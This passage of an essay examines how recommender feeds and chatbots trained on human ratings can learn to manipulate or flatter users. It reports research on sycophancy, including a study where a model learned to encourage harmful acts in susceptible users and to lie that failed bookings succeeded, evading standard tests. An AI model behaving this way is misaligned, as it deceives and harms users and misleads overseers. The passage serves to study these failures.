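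All of these users were simulated with equations, and the researchers chose how easily their preferences would move. A system can learn to polarise simulated users only if the simulation lets recommendations polarise them. The experiments on real feeds suggest that political attitudes move much less. The simulations therefore show that the incentive can exist and that learning algorithms can find it, but not how much an algorithm could gain from acting on it with real people.

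Some real platforms use reinforcement learning. Google researchers described such a recommender running on YouTube in 2019, and the Chinese video service Kuaishou reported in 2023 that it had deployed one to bring users back more often. But there is no good public evidence that either system learned to change what its users wanted. The ranking formula that X has published instead adds up predictions of what a viewer will do with a post. Facebook's downstream MSI predicted how other people would respond later in a chain of reshares, but it was still a prediction about people as they were, and it did not reward the system for changing them.

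The council example suggests what evidence from a deployed system might look like. A long-run system would at first show posts that it predicted would do worse, mainly to users whom it could change. A next-action system's objective would not favour this. Platforms also show low-scoring posts to learn about them, as X does for new authors, so an auditor would need access to the company's own predictions to check whether these posts were spread evenly or used to push people in a particular direction.

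### What would make it manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger find that definitions of manipulation can draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if its objective rewards influencing the person. Software could be said to have intent if it acts as it does because of that influence and would have acted differently without it. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of what is being done to her or how, and harmful if she ends up worse off. The four researchers don't claim that any one combination is correct, and they find each idea hard to measure.

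X's treatment of angry replies before July 2026 met some of the four criteria for manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but probably not all. The system had an incentive to provoke people, at least for a moment, because replies earned points. It probably lacked intent in the technical sense, since a model that predicts the next action would have shown the same posts even if they had no effect on people's beliefs and tastes. The process was fairly covert because users thought the feed matched their values better than it did, although anyone could read the code. Hostile posts make people angrier for a while, and whether that is serious enough to count as harm depends on the threshold. Someone who requires all four criteria would not call this manipulation, but someone who requires only covertness and harm might.

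The simulated recommender that polarises its users is the clearer case because it has both an incentive and intent, but harm is harder to establish than it looks. Suppose that after a month of attacks on the council, our user says she is glad to have learned the truth about it. She is better off by her present standards, but by the standards she had in the first week, something has gone wrong. Using her present standards would mean judging the system by views it helped to shape, while using only her earlier ones would rule out ever learning anything from a feed.

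Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Because the wording includes effects, a company can't escape the ban by showing that it had some other goal. According to a recital to the Act, the company need not have intended to cause significant harm.

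The ban also requires that the technique appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The word "purposefully" means that intent still matters to some extent, at least for techniques that aren't subliminal. The ban probably doesn't cover an ordinary feed that ranks a gloomy post too highly. A second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities, also covers effects as well as objectives, but only for vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Negativity bias and confirmation bias are not on that list, presumably because nearly everybody has them.

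### When intent matters

A month of needless anger harms a user just as much whether a manager planned it, tolerated it or never heard of it. Platforms should therefore have to measure and correct such effects without anyone first proving intent, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require that proof.

Intent matters much more for blame. Most legal systems distinguish between causing harm on purpose, causing it knowingly, taking a known risk, and failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed. When Facebook launched the 2018 change, the harshest plausible charge was that it should have looked harder. By April 2020 it had been warned repeatedly and had weighed the effect against engagement, so it was causing the harm knowingly, though still not on purpose. If Bier's account is accurate, X was in the same position at some time before July 2026.

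Intent also helps predict whether a remedy will last. An emergent effect may disappear when engineers change one weight, as much of the bad content apparently did when Facebook stopped counting angry reactions. If managers want the engagement that the effect brings, they have a reason to seek it by other means after the fix. A remedy may also fail to last if a system trained on long-run engagement has learned to change people, because removing one way of changing them leaves the reward for the others in place.

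## The same problem in language models trained on human ratings

A chatbot writes its answers instead of picking them from a pool of posts, but its training often includes a ranking system. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text (pre-training), then train it on examples of good answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). The last stage is usually preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot may learn to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means affirming what a user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy.

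### From raters' choices to a chatbot's habit

In the best-known kind of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It gives each answer a score, r, and developers fit the scores to people's choices with this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers answer A is one half, and a higher score for A raises it. Like the scoring function of a feed, the reward model ranks candidates by predicting how people will react to them. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

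Suppose our user tells a chatbot that the council overspent on the bridge, when the accounts show it didn't. If raters choose an answer that agrees with her over one that corrects her 56 per cent of the time, the formula gives the agreeing answer a lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a lead. Developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores but penalise it for moving far from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the result is:

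new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose 20 per cent of the original model's answers agreed with our user, and all answers of the same kind have the same score:

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with her |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 16 | 92% |

If a slight majority of raters prefer one kind of answer, the chatbot can therefore come to give it almost every time, much as choosing the top-ranked items for a feed magnifies a small bias.

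Raters who reject crude flattery would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose one in ten agreeing answers is so fawning that raters reject it 99 times out of 100. Agreeing answers would then score lower on average than corrections, yet at β = 4 the chatbot would still agree 37 per cent of the time, because training can drop the fawning answers and keep the rest. The risk is smaller for a model that already corrects her almost every time. If only 1 per cent of the original answers had agreed with her, the same training would raise the figure to about 3 per cent.

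Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user had made a mistake. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most questions, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 per cent. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

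### What raters preferred

The main early evidence on raters comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from data the AI company Anthropic had used to train assistants, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted which answer people had preferred in 71.3 per cent of pairs it had not seen, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

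Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, which is where the 56 per cent in the bridge example comes from. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

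Sharma and colleagues tested that case on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, so they were unusually persuasive.

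These human raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves. Some may have believed them, and others may have been persuaded by good writing, so their choices are weak evidence of confirmation bias. The workers who rated the 15,000 pairs were judging answers in their own conversations, so confirmation bias could affect their ratings directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

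Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. In its first statement, copied on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Facebook's two-year clickbait test points to the same danger of judging a change too early.

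The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of users' ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product, but that diagnosis comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an early assessment. OpenAI made several changes in the update at once and did not report results for a version without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so the effect was not a complete surprise, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone wanted it.

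### Why agreement rather than bad news

On a feed, an angry reply can count in a post's favour. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer expresses approval, so an answer that annoys the user will probably be rated lower. Ratings therefore mainly reward agreement and pleasantness, which makes confirmation bias easier to exploit than negativity bias. A chatbot also needs no browsing history to infer what users believe, because they often say so in their questions. It can then write new arguments for them, whereas a feed can only show arguments that somebody has posted.

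OpenAI reported that the withdrawn update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. Someone already furious with the council might have come away angrier because the model agreed with her. That is different from raters preferring negative answers in general. To test for negativity bias, researchers could ask people to choose between two equally accurate and agreeable answers, one of them gloomier.

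Ratings also complicate the idea of improving feeds by asking people what they want. Choosing the better of two answers is much closer to a stated preference than clicking is, yet it can still favour agreement, as ranking by stated preference did in the Twitter audit. The wording of the question matters too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people demanded truthfulness of AI more often than anything else. Our user may want a truthful chatbot and still give a thumbs-up to the answer that confirms her view.

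### Learning which users to flatter

A chatbot usually has little information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only what pleases them on average. Ordinary users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would use this information. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

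In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful act, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and behaved properly with the others.

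Suppose that 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only for sound advice and the other two only for encouragement. A model would earn 98 thumbs-up by giving everyone sound advice, two by encouraging everyone, and 100 by telling the groups apart and giving each what it rewards. Training on ratings therefore creates an incentive to tell the groups apart, and a company watching its average rating would see a small improvement, from 98% to 100%.

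Standard tests could also miss the change. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model did no worse than the original on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved scores on such tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 per cent of the mix. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In a booking task, though, the model had learned to lie that failed bookings had gone through, and with the filter in place it learned to talk users out of booking.

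The users were simulated, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained on user feedback can learn to identify a susceptible minority if one exists, but not how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

### How often models give in

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of small open models on multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. When the user added "I think the answer is" and a wrong option to the question, the models trained as assistants switched to that option 12 to 52 per cent of the time. When the user said the same thing after the model had answered, these models switched 61 to 100 per cent of the time. Most of them gave up high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones.

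Yang and colleagues tested three small open models on questions of opinion about politics, philosophy and research on language. The finished versions gave answers that matched the user's view 92 to 94 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. These rates may not hold for the largest commercial assistants.

Yao and colleagues point out that the rate of switching mixes up how far a suggestion moves the model with how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 50 per cent and the user's wrong answer 30 per cent, so that its own answer leads by ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.5. Another gives them 90 and 5 per cent, a lead of about 2.9. If the user's suggestion takes 1 off each lead, only the first model switches, though the suggestion moved both equally. The second model looks more independent, but if its own answer were wrong, a correct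 suggestion would be just as unlikely to change it.

These tests can measure accuracy, which is hard to do for a political feed, because the factual questions have known answers. But they provide little information about the people using the models. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the answers, although flattery depends on how someone receives it.

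The evidence on how sycophancy affects users is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people more overconfident and more extreme in their attitudes, and others in which the models promoted dependence and misled novices. OpenAI's trial users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, but Shapira and colleagues cite work suggesting that systems which rarely challenge a mistake feel less trustworthy. People may enjoy agreement in one conversation but trust the chatbot less once they notice that it always agrees, and a short trial would miss that loss of trust.

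### Whether the ratings are to blame

Models might agree with people for reasons unrelated to ratings. Pre-training text is full of people deferring to one another, and fine-tuning examples teach a model to be helpful and polite. Yang and colleagues tested this with SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

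Yao and colleagues found that different kinds of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. Models with only pre-training already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work that traces a similar effect to an early point in pre-training. But the models with only pre-training mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. Models began giving in to objections with supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then made this more common in OLMo 2 and less common in Tülu 3.

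Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3. Set beside the results from Yang and colleagues for the same model, it shows how much depends on the test:

| Test of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
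|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a short challenge (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |
| Drops a correct answer under escalating rebuttals (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Validates the user or avoids direct advice or challenge (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

The escalating rebuttals, some of which cited sources, had overturned most answers even before preference training, so the rate of giving in had less room to rise. That can't fully explain the difference, because preference training multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.5 under short challenges but only 1.15 under the rebuttals.

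Human raters did not cause the increase that Blank and colleagues found. For nearly half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers used a simple rule that ranked a large model's answer above a small model's. The large model happened to give in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. OLMo 3 also learned to give in, even though hardly any training examples showed a user disputing an answer and the preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the rate was 35 per cent. When they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better, it fell to 0.6 per cent.

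An AI judge chose most of the remaining preferred answers for OLMo 3, and all of them for Tülu 3. So for at least two of the three models Yang and colleagues studied, a small effect of preference training doesn't show that human ratings have a small effect. Human ratings may also have influenced the models earlier, because commercial models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and as a first check they measured how strongly different datasets activated a pattern inside the models linked to agreeing with the user. A large collection of human preferences activated it less than either the fine-tuning data or the preference data, which is some evidence against human preferences being the cause.

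Ratings are probably one of several causes of sycophancy, and they seem to strengthen a tendency that models already have. Sharma and colleagues saw this in Claude 2, which was sycophantic before reinforcement learning and became more so in some respects during it. How much of the increase comes from confirmation bias depends on who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models will become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answers than when a stranger does. Developers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on each kind of rating.
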